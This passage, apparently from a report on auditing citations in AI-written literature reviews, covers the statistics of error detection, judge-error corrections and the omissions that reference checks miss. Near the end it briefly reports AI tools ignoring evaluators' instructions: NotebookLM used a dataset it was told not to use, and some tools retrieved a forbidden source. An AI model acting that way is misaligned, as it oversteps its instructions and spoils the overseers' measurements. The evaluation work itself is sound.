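The human studies may also be more lenient. In an earlier study of their own journal, Baethge and a colleague accepted references for a claim that psychiatrists had long debated a subject if the cited papers were examples of the debate. A strict reader would want a source saying that the debate was long-standing. Onweller and colleagues' LLM judge, which counted uncertain cases as failures, might well reject those references.

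Even a fairly accurate LLM judge can overstate a low error rate. Suppose that 8% of an AI system's citations are wrong, the same as the human rate for major errors. The judge that Du and colleagues used passed 96% of the pairs that people called supported and failed 92% of the others. A judge that accurate would report an error rate of 11%. One that was right 90% of the time on both kinds of pair would report 16%, about twice the human rate, even though the AI system's true rate was the same.

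An expert reading the whole paper may notice a small error in a patient count that an LLM judge would accept, and the studies of human authors include such errors in their totals.

Finally, published papers have usually been edited and reviewed, while raw AI output hasn't. The human studies also cover mostly research articles, so the human error rate for literature reviews is uncertain. An AI error rate of 10% to 20% is not clearly worse than the human average. Higher rates could mean that the AI text is worse or that the audit counted errors more strictly.

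### Whether anyone has graded both blind

The best way to compare human and AI error rates would be to mix human-written and AI-written reviews of the same topics and have the same experts check the citations without knowing who wrote each review. None of the studies described here did that with full literature reviews. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reports that Mostafapour and colleagues compared reviews by people and by ChatGPT in 2024, but it doesn't describe how they graded the reviews.

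Skarlinski and colleagues came closest with their blind comparison, in which PaperQA2 did better than Wikipedia, but Wikipedia's articles on genes aren't expert reviews.

Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite when they compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which specialists write for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries, but the difference in how often they occurred would be smaller. If 30% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, about 68% of the AI summaries would, a little over twice as many.

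The comparison included only GPT-4 models, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. It left out Claude, whose summaries of abstracts had been among the least likely to overgeneralise. The human and AI texts were coded by the same rules, but the paper describes only one of the three coders as blind to each text's source, and that person coded only 100 texts.

The Spanish plume researchers could have run a small blind comparison between the three AI syntheses and a human-written review of the same 102 articles. Two specialists were already grading the AI syntheses blind. One was the review's lead author and would have recognised it, but the other had no part in writing it and could have graded a disguised extract alongside the AI texts. Instead, the team used the review only as an answer key.

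## How many references must be checked to find an error

Many of the audits described so far checked fewer than a hundred references per system. A sample that small can miss a real problem, or show a gap between two chatbots that a second run would reverse. Simple arithmetic shows how large both risks are.

### The chance of finding at least one error

The formula is the one used earlier for whole responses, with *p* now the share of references that are wrong and *n* the number picked at random:

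chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose 2% of a system's references are fabricated and an auditor checks 30. The chance that all 30 are sound is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so the auditor finds a fabrication only 45% of the time. Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance:

| True error rate | Found by 10 checks | Found by 30 checks | Found by 100 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
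|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% | 59 |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% | 149 |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.14% | 1% | 4% | 13% | 2,139 |

The last row is the rate in İlter's re-audit of AI survey papers.

The same formula works for whole documents. In the conference papers that *HalluCitation Matters* examined, the share affected rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. An auditor who checked 200 papers from each year would almost certainly have found an affected one from 2025, but would have had only a 43% chance of finding one from 2024. An auditor who found none from 2024 could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the problem began in 2025.

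### What a clean sample rules out

When a check of *n* references finds no errors, the same formula can be used to estimate how high the true error rate *p* could be. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well for samples larger than about 30.

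All 47 of OpenEvidence's references in the hypospadias audit were real. By the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on its fabrication rate is still 3/47, or about 6%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a more general expression for trials with no adverse events, since researchers may want another confidence level. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, which raises OpenEvidence's limit to about 10%.

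Whether a check finds any errors also depends on how thorough it is. When a drug trial reports no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. If a reference checker catches only half of all fabrications, 47 checks that find none are equivalent to about 23 perfect checks, and the upper limit on the fabrication rate doubles to 13%.

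### When the sample is most of the list

These formulas assume that the list is much longer than the sample. A single review has perhaps 60 references, and each correct one that an auditor checks makes the remaining ones more likely to be wrong.

Suppose three of the 60 references are fabricated. The first check misses them with probability 57/60, the second then misses them with probability 56/59, and so on. After 30 checks, the chance of missing all three is 12%, compared with 21% under the simple formula. A 95% chance of finding at least one takes 38 checks instead of 59.

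A single fabricated reference is harder to find, because the chance of finding it equals the share of the list checked. For a 95% chance, an editor has to check 57 of the 60 references. Most affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two fabricated references, so an editor who wants to catch them should look up every reference.

A finite list also reduces the number of references that must be checked to estimate an error rate. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, calculates how many cattle to test to estimate a disease's prevalence to within 3 percentage points, when 15% are expected to have it. For a very large population, the number is about 545. The same formula gives 286 for a list of 600 references.

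The correction applies only to conclusions about that list. Walters and Wilder looked up all 636 references in their 84 texts, so their rates for those texts have no sampling error. But estimating what GPT-4 would have cited on other topics means treating the 84 texts as a sample, and the correction does not apply to that estimate.

### How uncertain a measured rate is

If an auditor finds three fabricated references among ten, the measured rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60%. (This is the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula.) With 30 out of 100, the interval narrows to 22–40%, and with 300 out of 1,000, to 27–33%.

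*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, the neurocritical care audit, has ten references for each combination of model and topic. On one type of severe stroke, GPT-5.3 and DeepSeek-V3 fabricated none and Grok-4 fabricated three. The 95% confidence interval for none out of ten reaches 28%, so it overlaps heavily with Grok-4's. If one model fabricated none, another would have to fabricate at least five for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test, even if all the references were independent.

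Rankings based on ten references are unreliable too. If one model's true fabrication rate is 20% and another's is 40%, a sample of ten references from each will show the better model tied or behind about 22% of the time. The audit reports a 30% to 80% chance of detecting small-to-moderate differences between topics, and calls its topic results exploratory.

Some of its differences are too large for that explanation. On raised pressure in the skull, GPT-5.3 fabricated seven of ten references and Grok-4 fabricated none, although Grok was much worse overall. But the auditors ran each prompt only once, so all ten references for each model and topic came from one answer.

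### Why references from the same text count for less

References in the same text tend to be good or bad together. They share a topic and a prompt, and one bad turn early in an answer can affect everything after it. The tenth reference from a text therefore adds less information than the first reference from a new one. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of references per text and *r* is the correlation between references in the same text. The references are independent at *r* = 0, while at *r* = 1 every reference in a text has the same status, so checking one would be enough.

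Walters and Wilder's texts have 7.6 references on average. If *r* is 0.2, the design effect is 2.3, and the 636 references provide about as much information as 275 independent ones. Stevenson also gives a version of this calculation for texts of unequal length, where long lists add repetition. With the spread that Walters and Wilder report, that version lowers the 275 to roughly 240.

The value of 0.2 is an assumption. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.2, though the range is very wide. The neurocritical care audit publishes the rate for every answer, so its correlations can be estimated directly. The design effect is the actual variance of a rate divided by the variance that independent references would produce, and *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*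 gives the formula for getting from there to *r*:

| Model | Fabricated references per answer, out of ten | Design effect | Estimated *r* | 100 references are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 0 to 9 | 4.3 | 0.36 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0 to 7 | 2.9 | 0.22 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 to 2 | About 1 | About 0 | About 100 |

With only ten answers per model, the estimates are rough, and the effect of a hard topic can't be distinguished from that of an unlucky session. Still, clustering was clearly severe for Grok. The interval around its 50% fabrication rate is about 30–70%, but it would have been 40–60% if the references had been independent.

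An auditor with time for 100 checks should therefore spread them across many texts. At *r* = 0.2, checking ten references from each of ten texts gives as much information as 36 independent checks, while checking two from each of 50 texts gives as much as 83. The planning paper for a national health survey, *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)*, likewise recommends adding places to visit before adding people in each place. Someone who wants to know whether one particular review is sound should instead check as much of that review as possible.

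Clustering can also cause an audit to miss rare errors completely. In İlter's re-audit, 11 of the 13 fabricated references were in two of the 50 papers. An audit of ten papers chosen at random would have checked about 1,800 references, but would have missed both of those papers with probability 40/50 × 39/49, or 0.64. It would have found no fabricated references at all 40% of the time if the other two were in separate papers, or 50% if they were in the same paper. If the 13 had been scattered at random, checking 1,800 references would have found at least one 93% of the time.

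İlter's published interval of 0.08–0.25% treats the references as independent. The bunching implies a design effect of at least about 5, which would widen the interval to roughly 0.05–0.45%.

GPTZero's scan of the NeurIPS conference shows the same clustering on a larger scale. The 100 fabricated references that Ansari analysed were in 53 papers. If they had been scattered at random among all the papers scanned, they would have been in about 99.

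### When the checker makes mistakes

This section has so far assumed a perfect checker. A real checker has a sensitivity, which is the share of fabricated references that it flags, and a specificity, which is the share of sound references that it passes.

A checker with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, much better than the free tools tested so far, would flag about 12 of the 13 fabrications in İlter's 9,012 references. It would also flag 1% of the sound references, another 90. The measured fabrication rate would be 1.1%, eight times the true 0.14%, and only one in nine flagged references would be fabricated.

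If the auditor knows both numbers, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can recover the true rate:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction by treating flags as a mix of caught errors and false alarms. In the example, subtracting the 1% of false alarms from the 1.12% flagged leaves about 0.125%, and dividing by 0.89 gives 0.14%.

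Correcting for an LLM judge's mistakes matters most when the error rate is low. Based on the mistakes DeepResearch Bench's judge made when tested against people, the correction would lower OpenAI's error rate from 22% to about 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 6.3% to about 2.6%.

The estimated true error rate is also very sensitive to the checker's specificity when errors are rare. If specificity were 99.2% instead of 99%, the estimate from the same flags would be 0.36%. If it were 98.8%, the estimate would be negative. An auditor who tested the checker on 1,000 sound references couldn't tell these specificities apart.

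Small test sets make this worse. Badalova and Mayr's results give RefChecker a specificity of 49%, based on only 71 sound references. If RefChecker flagged 55% of the references in a new audit, the formula would put the share of problem references at 9%. But with so small a sample, the true specificity could be anywhere from 38% to 61%, and this uncertainty alone would let the corrected rate range from zero to about 27%.

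Researchers outside citation auditing have run into this problem too. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* corrected the rates at which models recommended items missing from a catalogue. For films, the specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic check flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, so a correction could not have raised the estimated defect rate above zero.

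The checker must also make mistakes at the same rate on the audited references as it did in testing. GPT-5.2 did not meet this condition in *CiteAudit*, where it made no mistakes on clean database entries but did much worse on real manuscripts.

Comparing models is harder when the judge makes more mistakes on one than on another. Suppose two models both get 10% of citations wrong, but one writes longer sentences that the judge misreads more often. The judge passes 96% of the first model's good citations and only 90% of the second's. An auditor who measures the judge's accuracy on the first model and uses it to correct both models' error rates would report 10% and 16%.

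*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found larger gaps than this when judges marked biology answers from two models. A common measure of a judge's quality is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. One judge scored 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. The correction divides by this number, so a low value magnifies any mismatch. In one of Fiedler's cases, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

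### Combining software with a hand-checked sample

Prediction-powered inference takes a different route. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a few human labels with many machine predictions without assuming anything about how the machine works. For an error rate, the estimate is:

rate = share flagged in the full set + (share wrong by hand − share flagged), both measured in the hand-checked sample

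Suppose software flags 11% of 10,000 references, and an auditor then checks a random 300 by hand. The software had flagged 12% of the 300, but only 5% of the 300 are wrong, so it overstates the error rate in the sample by 7 points. Subtracting 7 points from 11% gives an estimate of 4% for the full set. The hand check alone would have given 5%, but the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of flagged references than the full set.

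Prediction-powered inference mainly requires that the hand-checked references come from the same population as the rest. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) adds that the predictor must be independent of the data, so an auditor shouldn't tune the checker on the references used to correct it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the Rogan–Gladen formula still works when the labelled set has a different share of errors, provided the checker's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. An auditor could therefore measure a checker on a test set with many fake references and use the formula, but prediction-powered inference from that set would be biased.

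Neither method is guaranteed to reduce the number of hand checks. Lee and colleagues compare the corrected estimate with one made by using the same number of hand checks directly on the audited references. By their formula, a judge that is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect items gives a more precise estimate only if the true error rate is between 17% and 83%. For a judge that is right 99% of the time, the range starts at about 1%. Fabricated references in published papers are usually rarer than that, so hand checks alone would estimate their rate more precisely.

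The original form of prediction-powered inference has the same weakness. At a true rate of 0.14%, the result from the checker with 99% specificity differs from a careful human's about 1% of the time, nearly always because of a false alarm. Those differences would make the interval about 2.7 times as wide as the one from the hand-checked sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting the weight given to the predictions. In this example the weight would be very small, and the software would save only about a tenth of the hand checks.

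Clustering and checker error can both affect the same rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for both by repeating its calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing whole papers at random and varying the checker's sensitivity and specificity within their uncertainty. Citation audits could use the same procedure with little extra work.

### Which references to check

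In a simple random sample, every reference has the same chance of selection, so the result needs no adjustment. However, the sample may include very few references from small groups. In Walters and Wilder's audit, GPT-4 fabricated book chapters more often than any other type of work, but only 23 of its 414 references were book chapters, so a random sample of 50 would include about three.

Stratified sampling divides the list into groups and samples each one separately. It estimates the overall rate more precisely when references within a group are alike and the groups differ. The auditor has to weight each group by its size in the full list. A plain average of GPT-4's rates for articles, books, chapters and websites would be 26%, above the correct 18%, because chapters would count as much as articles.

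Software flags are an obvious way to form the groups. *Testing Our Foundations* came close to this design. It searched Semantic Scholar for 904 titles from references that seemed to cite computing-education venues but hadn't matched automatically. People then searched manually for the 239 titles that had no match. But checking flagged references by hand gives only a minimum count unless someone also checks a large sample of the unflagged ones. If an audit has 10,000 unflagged references and a random sample of 300 are all sound, the rule of three still allows up to 100 fabrications among the 10,000.

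An auditor can also check a larger share of the most important claims, such as a drug dose or a figure that the review's conclusion depends on. Suppose a review has ten such claims and 90 background claims, and the auditor checks all ten and a random 18 of the 90. Two of the important claims and one background claim are unsupported. The raw error rate is 3 out of 28, or 11%. But each background claim checked represents five in the review, so the estimated rate for the whole review is (2 + 5) ÷ 100, or 7%. The 20% error rate among the important claims is probably more useful to a reader than either figure.

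An auditor can estimate the error rate from a sample only if they set each reference's chance of being selected in advance. Checking only the references that look suspicious may well find the worst errors, but it can't show how common errors are overall.

### What the main audits could have detected

The table applies these formulas to several audits, with *r* = 0.2 except where stated. The fourth column gives the lowest error rate at which an audit had a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The fifth gives the smallest difference between two groups that it had an 80% chance of finding significant:

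smallest difference = 2.8 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

The *p* values are the rates the audit reported, and the *n* values are the numbers of independent references its samples were worth.

| Audit and comparison | Items checked (texts) | Worth | Smallest detectable rate | Smallest detectable difference | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 222 (42) and 414 (42) | 120 and 149 | 2.5% and 2.0% | 15 points | 37 points |
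| Skarlinski and colleagues: WikiCrow and Wikipedia | 171 and 169, assuming one statement per article | 171 and 169 | 1.7% and 1.8% | 13 points | 22 points |
| Neurocritical care audit: Grok-4 and GPT-5.3 | 100 (10) each | 36 each | 8% | 31 points | 23 points |
| Kang and colleagues: DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4o | 39 (10) and 33 (10) | 25 and 23 | 11% and 12% | 34 points | 18 points |
| Linardon and colleagues: depression and body dysmorphic disorder | 68 (2) and 48 (2) | 9 each | 28% and 30% | 49 points | 23 points |
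| Bhattacharyya and colleagues: GPT-3.5 | 115 (30) | 73 | 4% | No comparison | – |
| İlter's re-audit | 9,012 (50) | 245 | 1.2% | No comparison | – |

These figures are approximate, especially for Linardon and colleagues, whose four texts are too few for the formula to be reliable. The figures also depend on the checkers having made no mistakes.

The first two comparisons had samples large enough to reliably detect the differences they reported, but the next three didn't. Those three differences may be real, but audits of that size would often miss a true difference as large as the one reported. The neurocritical care audit reports a power of over 99% for its main comparisons between models. That figure can't apply to its comparison of Grok-4 with GPT-5.3 on fabrication, which had about a 50% chance of detecting a true 23-point difference.

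İlter's re-audit found a fabrication rate of 0.14%, far below the smallest detectable rate of 1.2% in its row. That 1.2% assumes a correlation of 0.2, which is probably much too high for rare fabrications in long reference lists. The way fabrications actually cluster implies a correlation closer to 0.02 or 0.04, and at those values the smallest detectable rate would be around 0.2%.

Audits will have to grow as systems improve. An auditor needs about 2,300 independent references from each system to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a fabrication rate of 2% from one of 1%. With ten references per answer and *r* = 0.2, the number rises to 6,500 references from 650 answers. If the auditor checks only two references per answer, 2,800 references from 1,400 answers are enough, and generating the extra answers costs far less than checking the extra references.

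## What checking the listed references cannot show

An auditor who samples a review's references will never select a paper the review left out, however large the sample is. A review can therefore pass every check described so far and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Ten trials and four citations

Suppose ten equally large trials have tested weekly balance classes. The classes reduced falls by 30% in four and made no difference in the other six. A review cites the four, reports each result correctly, and concludes that the classes reduce falls by about 30%.

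All four references exist and their details are right. Each paper supports the sentence that cites it, so citation accuracy and citation coverage are both 100%. But the average reduction across all ten trials is 12%, and most of the trials found no reduction. Checking a larger sample of the references wouldn't reveal this, because the whole list contains no errors.

To count omissions, the auditor needs a different sampling frame: a list of the papers that the review should have considered.

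### Papers the tools didn't find

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* had such a list, made up of the 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume. Five tools, with differing access to publishers' sites, each found from 7 to 42 of these articles, and together they found 57. Most of the 102 mention the plume only in passing, so a review could reasonably leave them out. Omissions matter more among the 18 articles that discuss the plume in substance, and each tool found only 4 to 12 of those. None of the tools named a 1998 paper by Gray and Marshall, one of just four articles specifically about the plume.

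Together, the tools found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, and Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles. Codex could access the site and found eight. Checking the references Claude Code listed would not have revealed that all of the society's articles were missing.

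Access explains fewer of the omissions that Lau and Golder (2025) found in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*. They compared the results of the research assistant Elicit with four published reviews, on vaping, physical activity, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction. On average, Elicit found and accepted 39.5% of the eligible studies. Another 91 never appeared in its results, although 76 of them were in Semantic Scholar, the index it searches. Elicit keeps only the 500 papers it ranks as most relevant, so it probably ranked those 76 too low. It found 34 more but rejected them, including one that scored 4.8 when papers needed to score above 4.8.

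Elicit did worse still in *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, finding 26 of the 106 studies included in four glaucoma reviews. Wong, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a similar weakness in deep-research tools in *Deep Research Agents*. In a radiology comparison they summarise, the tools' searches had high precision but only moderate recall, so most of the papers the tools found were suitable, but they missed others. Checking the listed references would show the high precision but not the missed papers.

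### Experts' lists are incomplete too

These comparisons use a human search as the standard, but people miss papers too. In all four of Lau and Golder's cases, Elicit found eligible studies that the original reviewers hadn't, 11 in total. The original searches had an average sensitivity of 94.5%, but that figure excludes any study that both searches missed. Of the 81 eligible studies that Elicit accepted, the reviewers had found 70, or 86%. If those 81 were typical, the reviewers missed about one eligible study in seven. The 81 may not be typical, since some came from journals outside the main medical databases.

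The disagreement is much larger when the human search is less formal. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) covered eight planned research projects. For each one, an expert (a graduate student or postdoc working on the topic) chose up to 50 of the most important papers. Other students gave a short description of the project to three tools from mid-2025, all with web search, and the expert then judged whether the papers the tools returned were relevant.

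| Tool | Papers listed | Also chosen by the expert | Relevant, but not chosen by the expert | Irrelevant | Overlap, as a share of the combined set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 219 | 17 | 118 | 84 | 4.3% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 157 | 18 | 119 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Gemini | 325 | 11 | 157 | 157 | 2.2% |

The percentages in the last column are low partly because the combined set includes the irrelevant papers. The experts chose 194 papers in all, and the tools found 9%, 9% and 6% of them. Hell and colleagues also counted a match only if the expert and the tool had put the paper in the same category, such as "review" or "recent". That rule can't have excluded many matches, because when they later ignored the categories, the number of AI references missing from the experts' lists fell only from 655 to 641, and some of that drop came from duplicates.

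Only 11% of ChatGPT Deep Research's papers would count as correct if each expert's list were the standard, but the same experts judged 87% of the papers relevant. An auditor who scores a tool against one person's list will therefore count many relevant papers as mistakes.

But a paper can be relevant without being important. The experts chose about 24 papers per project when they could have chosen 50, so they might have seen many of the tools' papers and decided not to include them. Each project also had only one expert, so we can't tell whether a 5% overlap is unusually low or about what two physicists' lists would share.

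Hell and colleagues repeated one project in July 2026 with a newer model, ChatGPT Pro 5.5. It listed 44 papers, including 4 of the expert's 14, and made no errors in the details of the other 40. ChatGPT-4o had also found 4 of the 14, so on this one project the newer model's selection was no closer to the expert's, even though its references were accurate. The expert had included foundational work on field theory, while both models kept close to the project's keywords.

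The length of the reference lists can distort the comparison too. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ReportBench*, wrote 100 research prompts based on published survey papers and counted how many of each survey's references the tools cited. OpenAI's deep-research tool cited 3.3% and Google's 3.6%. But the surveys had 153 references on average, and OpenAI's reports had about ten. Even if all ten had been in the survey, the figure would have been only about 6.5%. Li and colleagues sensibly treat this measure as a secondary signal.

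A list with written inclusion criteria is a fairer standard, because the auditor can apply those criteria to any extra papers the tool finds. Lau and Golder did this by asking the original reviewers whether Elicit's additional studies qualified.

### Answers that give one side

Omissions matter most when they all favour the same conclusion. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured this with their 168 leading questions about public controversies. They counted an answer as one-sided unless it included at least one statement for the position in the question and at least one against it.

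By that test, GPT-5's deep-research mode gave one-sided answers to 55% of the questions. The rate was 63% for both You.com's and Perplexity's deep-research modes, 80% for Gemini's, 95% for Copilot's Think Deeper and 0% for You.com's ARI. GPT-5 gave mostly arguments for a ban on bottled water when the researchers asked why we should ban it, and mostly arguments against a ban when they asked why we should not.

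The exact rates may be unreliable, since other figures in the same table look wrong. The test is also easy to pass, because a report needed only one opposing statement and GPT-5's reports averaged 142 statements. The review of balance classes could pass by adding that some studies found no benefit, without citing any of the six.

When two opposite prompts produce opposite reports, that is good evidence that at least one report left something out, even though every citation in both could be accurate. A one-sided answer isn't necessarily wrong, though. Someone who asks for reasons to ban bottled water has asked for one side, and on a settled question an evenly balanced answer would mislead. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues didn't judge which answers were right.

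### Real references from the wrong field

In *BizSage*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 20 literature surveys in economics and business from their own system, also called BizSage, and 20 from each of several rivals. They looked up every reference in Crossref, checked the unmatched ones by hand, and judged whether each cited work belonged to the right field.

BizSage invented none of its 894 references. InternAgent-1.5 invented 5 of its 98, and about 40% of its valid references came from unrelated fields, a fault the researchers call "domain drift". Checking only whether references exist would give InternAgent-1.5 an error rate of 5%, although over 40% of its references were invented or off the subject. Two other systems cited nothing in their surveys, so they have no error rate and could not be ranked by it.

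BizSage's developers audited their own product, and their discussion of the audit gives no figure for domain drift. They found no invented references, which is unsurprising because BizSage retrieves from a fixed collection of over 130,000 papers from 73 journals. That collection contains no working papers, conference papers or preprints, where much new economics appears first, so BizSage will miss some recent research.

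### What specialists noticed

Specialists already know the literature, so they can notice some omissions and false statements without a formal list. In early 2025, Ong, Merle and colleagues had four tools write a review of their own field, oculomics, which looks for signs of general disease in the eye (*Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, 2025). OpenAI's deep-research tool did best, and the team had experts and non-experts assess that tool's reviews.

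The non-experts struggled to tell the AI's work from an ordinary review. The experts thought it seemed factually sound on the whole, but found several problems:

- Some references were invented, and some real ones had slightly altered titles.
- The text described prospective trials that had never taken place.
- It claimed that no AI device in the field had regulatory approval, which was false.
- Several sections had no citations, especially towards the end of the longer reviews.
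- Some passages paraphrased earlier reviews instead of drawing on the original studies.

A reference check would have caught the first problem but could have missed the others, because they involve the text or the choice of source.

Ong and colleagues don't report how often each problem occurred, and their results provide little evidence about missing papers. The tool had not consistently included landmark studies, so the team listed some essential ones in the prompt. This corrected part of the selection before the experts read the reviews.

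Experts may also rate a review well despite omissions they notice. In *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (2026), AI-written reviews left out influential studies, yet experts rated every review at least "good". The researchers acknowledge that their limited choice of archives may have caused some of the omissions.

### Claims without a source of their own

A support check can also miss statements that have no citation. After removing common knowledge, Li and colleagues counted an average of 88.2 cited and 38.9 uncited statements in OpenAI's reports, and 96.2 and 49.6 in Google's. An auditor who checks only claim-source pairs would leave out about a third of the factual statements.

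OpenAI's cited statements matched their sources 79% of the time, but only about 55% of all its factual statements had a matching source. For Google, the figures were 73% and about 48%.

Li and colleagues also checked the uncited statements by having two Gemini models search the web and vote on each one. The models rated 96% of OpenAI's statements and 92% of Google's as correct. Most uncited statements may therefore be true, although Google made both models. A reader would still have to find the evidence, and the check doesn't show where the tool got its information.

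Claims about totals and trends cause a different problem. Suppose a review says that most trials since 2015 have found a benefit, and cites five that did. None of the five shows what most trials found. A strict judge would fail all five pairs, and a lenient one might pass them as examples. Neither verdict would show whether the claim is true, because that depends on the trials the review didn't cite.

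Audits treat these statements in several ways:

| Audit | Statement with no citation | Statement that combines several sources |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | Counts against recall | Passes if the cited sources support it together |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Counts against recall | Fails as an incomplete citation if a needed source is missing |
| SourceCheckup | Fails unless a source in the response supports it | Needs one source that supports all of it |
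| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Can count as unsupported, but doesn't affect citation accuracy | Each source tested separately |
| Du and colleagues | Dropped | Each source tested separately |
| Li and colleagues | Counted and checked separately | Each source tested separately |

The audits that checked only whether references exist ignored uncited statements altogether.

None of these audits appears to report separate results for claims that no study exists. A paper about one trial can't support the statement that nobody has tested balance classes in people over 90. A recent systematic review might, but otherwise the auditor has to search the literature. Disproving such a claim is easier, because one counterexample is enough. Ong and colleagues could show that the claim about regulatory approval was false by citing their own earlier review of AI eye-imaging devices.

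### Designs that can find omissions

The most direct method is an independent search, in which someone writes inclusion criteria, searches for eligible studies without looking at the AI's review, and compares the two lists. This is slow. The reviewers in Lau and Golder's four cases screened between 347 and 6,308 records each, and a systematic review typically takes 6 to 18 months.

Using a published systematic review avoids most of that work, but a tool with web access may find the review and copy its references. NotebookLM used the public dataset of Spanish plume articles despite an instruction not to, so the researchers couldn't score its search. Li and colleagues told their tools to ignore anything published after a cut-off date, but some retrieved the original survey anyway, and the researchers had to explicitly forbid citing it. The published review may also have missed studies. *Automated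 citation searching in systematic review production* warns that this can make a new search method look worse than it is.

Auditors can also compare each stage of a tool's work with the experts' records, as *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) does for retrieval, screening and data extraction. This shows whether the tool failed to find a missing study or found it and then excluded it, which are faults that need different fixes.

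An auditor can also sample a review's conclusions instead of its references. For each conclusion, the auditor gathers the relevant studies, works out what they show together, and traces any disagreement with the review to a missing or misread study. Cochrane reviews help because they often publish each study's result and its weight in the combined estimate. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) reproduces one such analysis, of two trials of the cholera vaccine Shanchol. The vaccine lowered the risk by 76% in one trial and 45% in the other, and the combined estimate is 64%. A review that cited only the first trial could report it accurately and still overstate the benefit by 12 percentage points.

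That study gives models the same evidence the reviewers had and tests whether they reach the same conclusions, so it doesn't test how well they search. An auditor could run the same questions twice, once with the studies supplied and once with the tool finding its own. Comparing the results would show how much of the error came from the search. Even if the auditor needed only a day to gather the evidence for each conclusion, ten conclusions would take two working weeks.

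Quicker checks can find some omissions, but they don't measure how common omissions are. An auditor can ask the AI the same question twice, worded from each side, and compare the reference lists. Or a specialist can, before reading the AI's review, list the ten studies that any good review should cite.

Even a thorough literature search can't find unpublished trials. If the six trials that found no effect from balance classes had not been published, a systematic review might also have reported a 30% reduction. Trial registries can reveal some unpublished trials. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes using registries to compare actual success rates with published ones across medical fields, to see whether models make more errors where the published record is more biased. It doesn't report results from such a test.

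Independent searches may eventually take much less work with AI. *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2025) cites a claim that a system called Otto-SR reproduced and updated an issue of Cochrane reviews in two days, work that would traditionally take about 12 person-years. But an auditor who used one AI tool to check another's omissions would need to know that the two tools searched differently. If the same publisher had blocked both, they would miss the same papers, and the auditor would not find those omissions.
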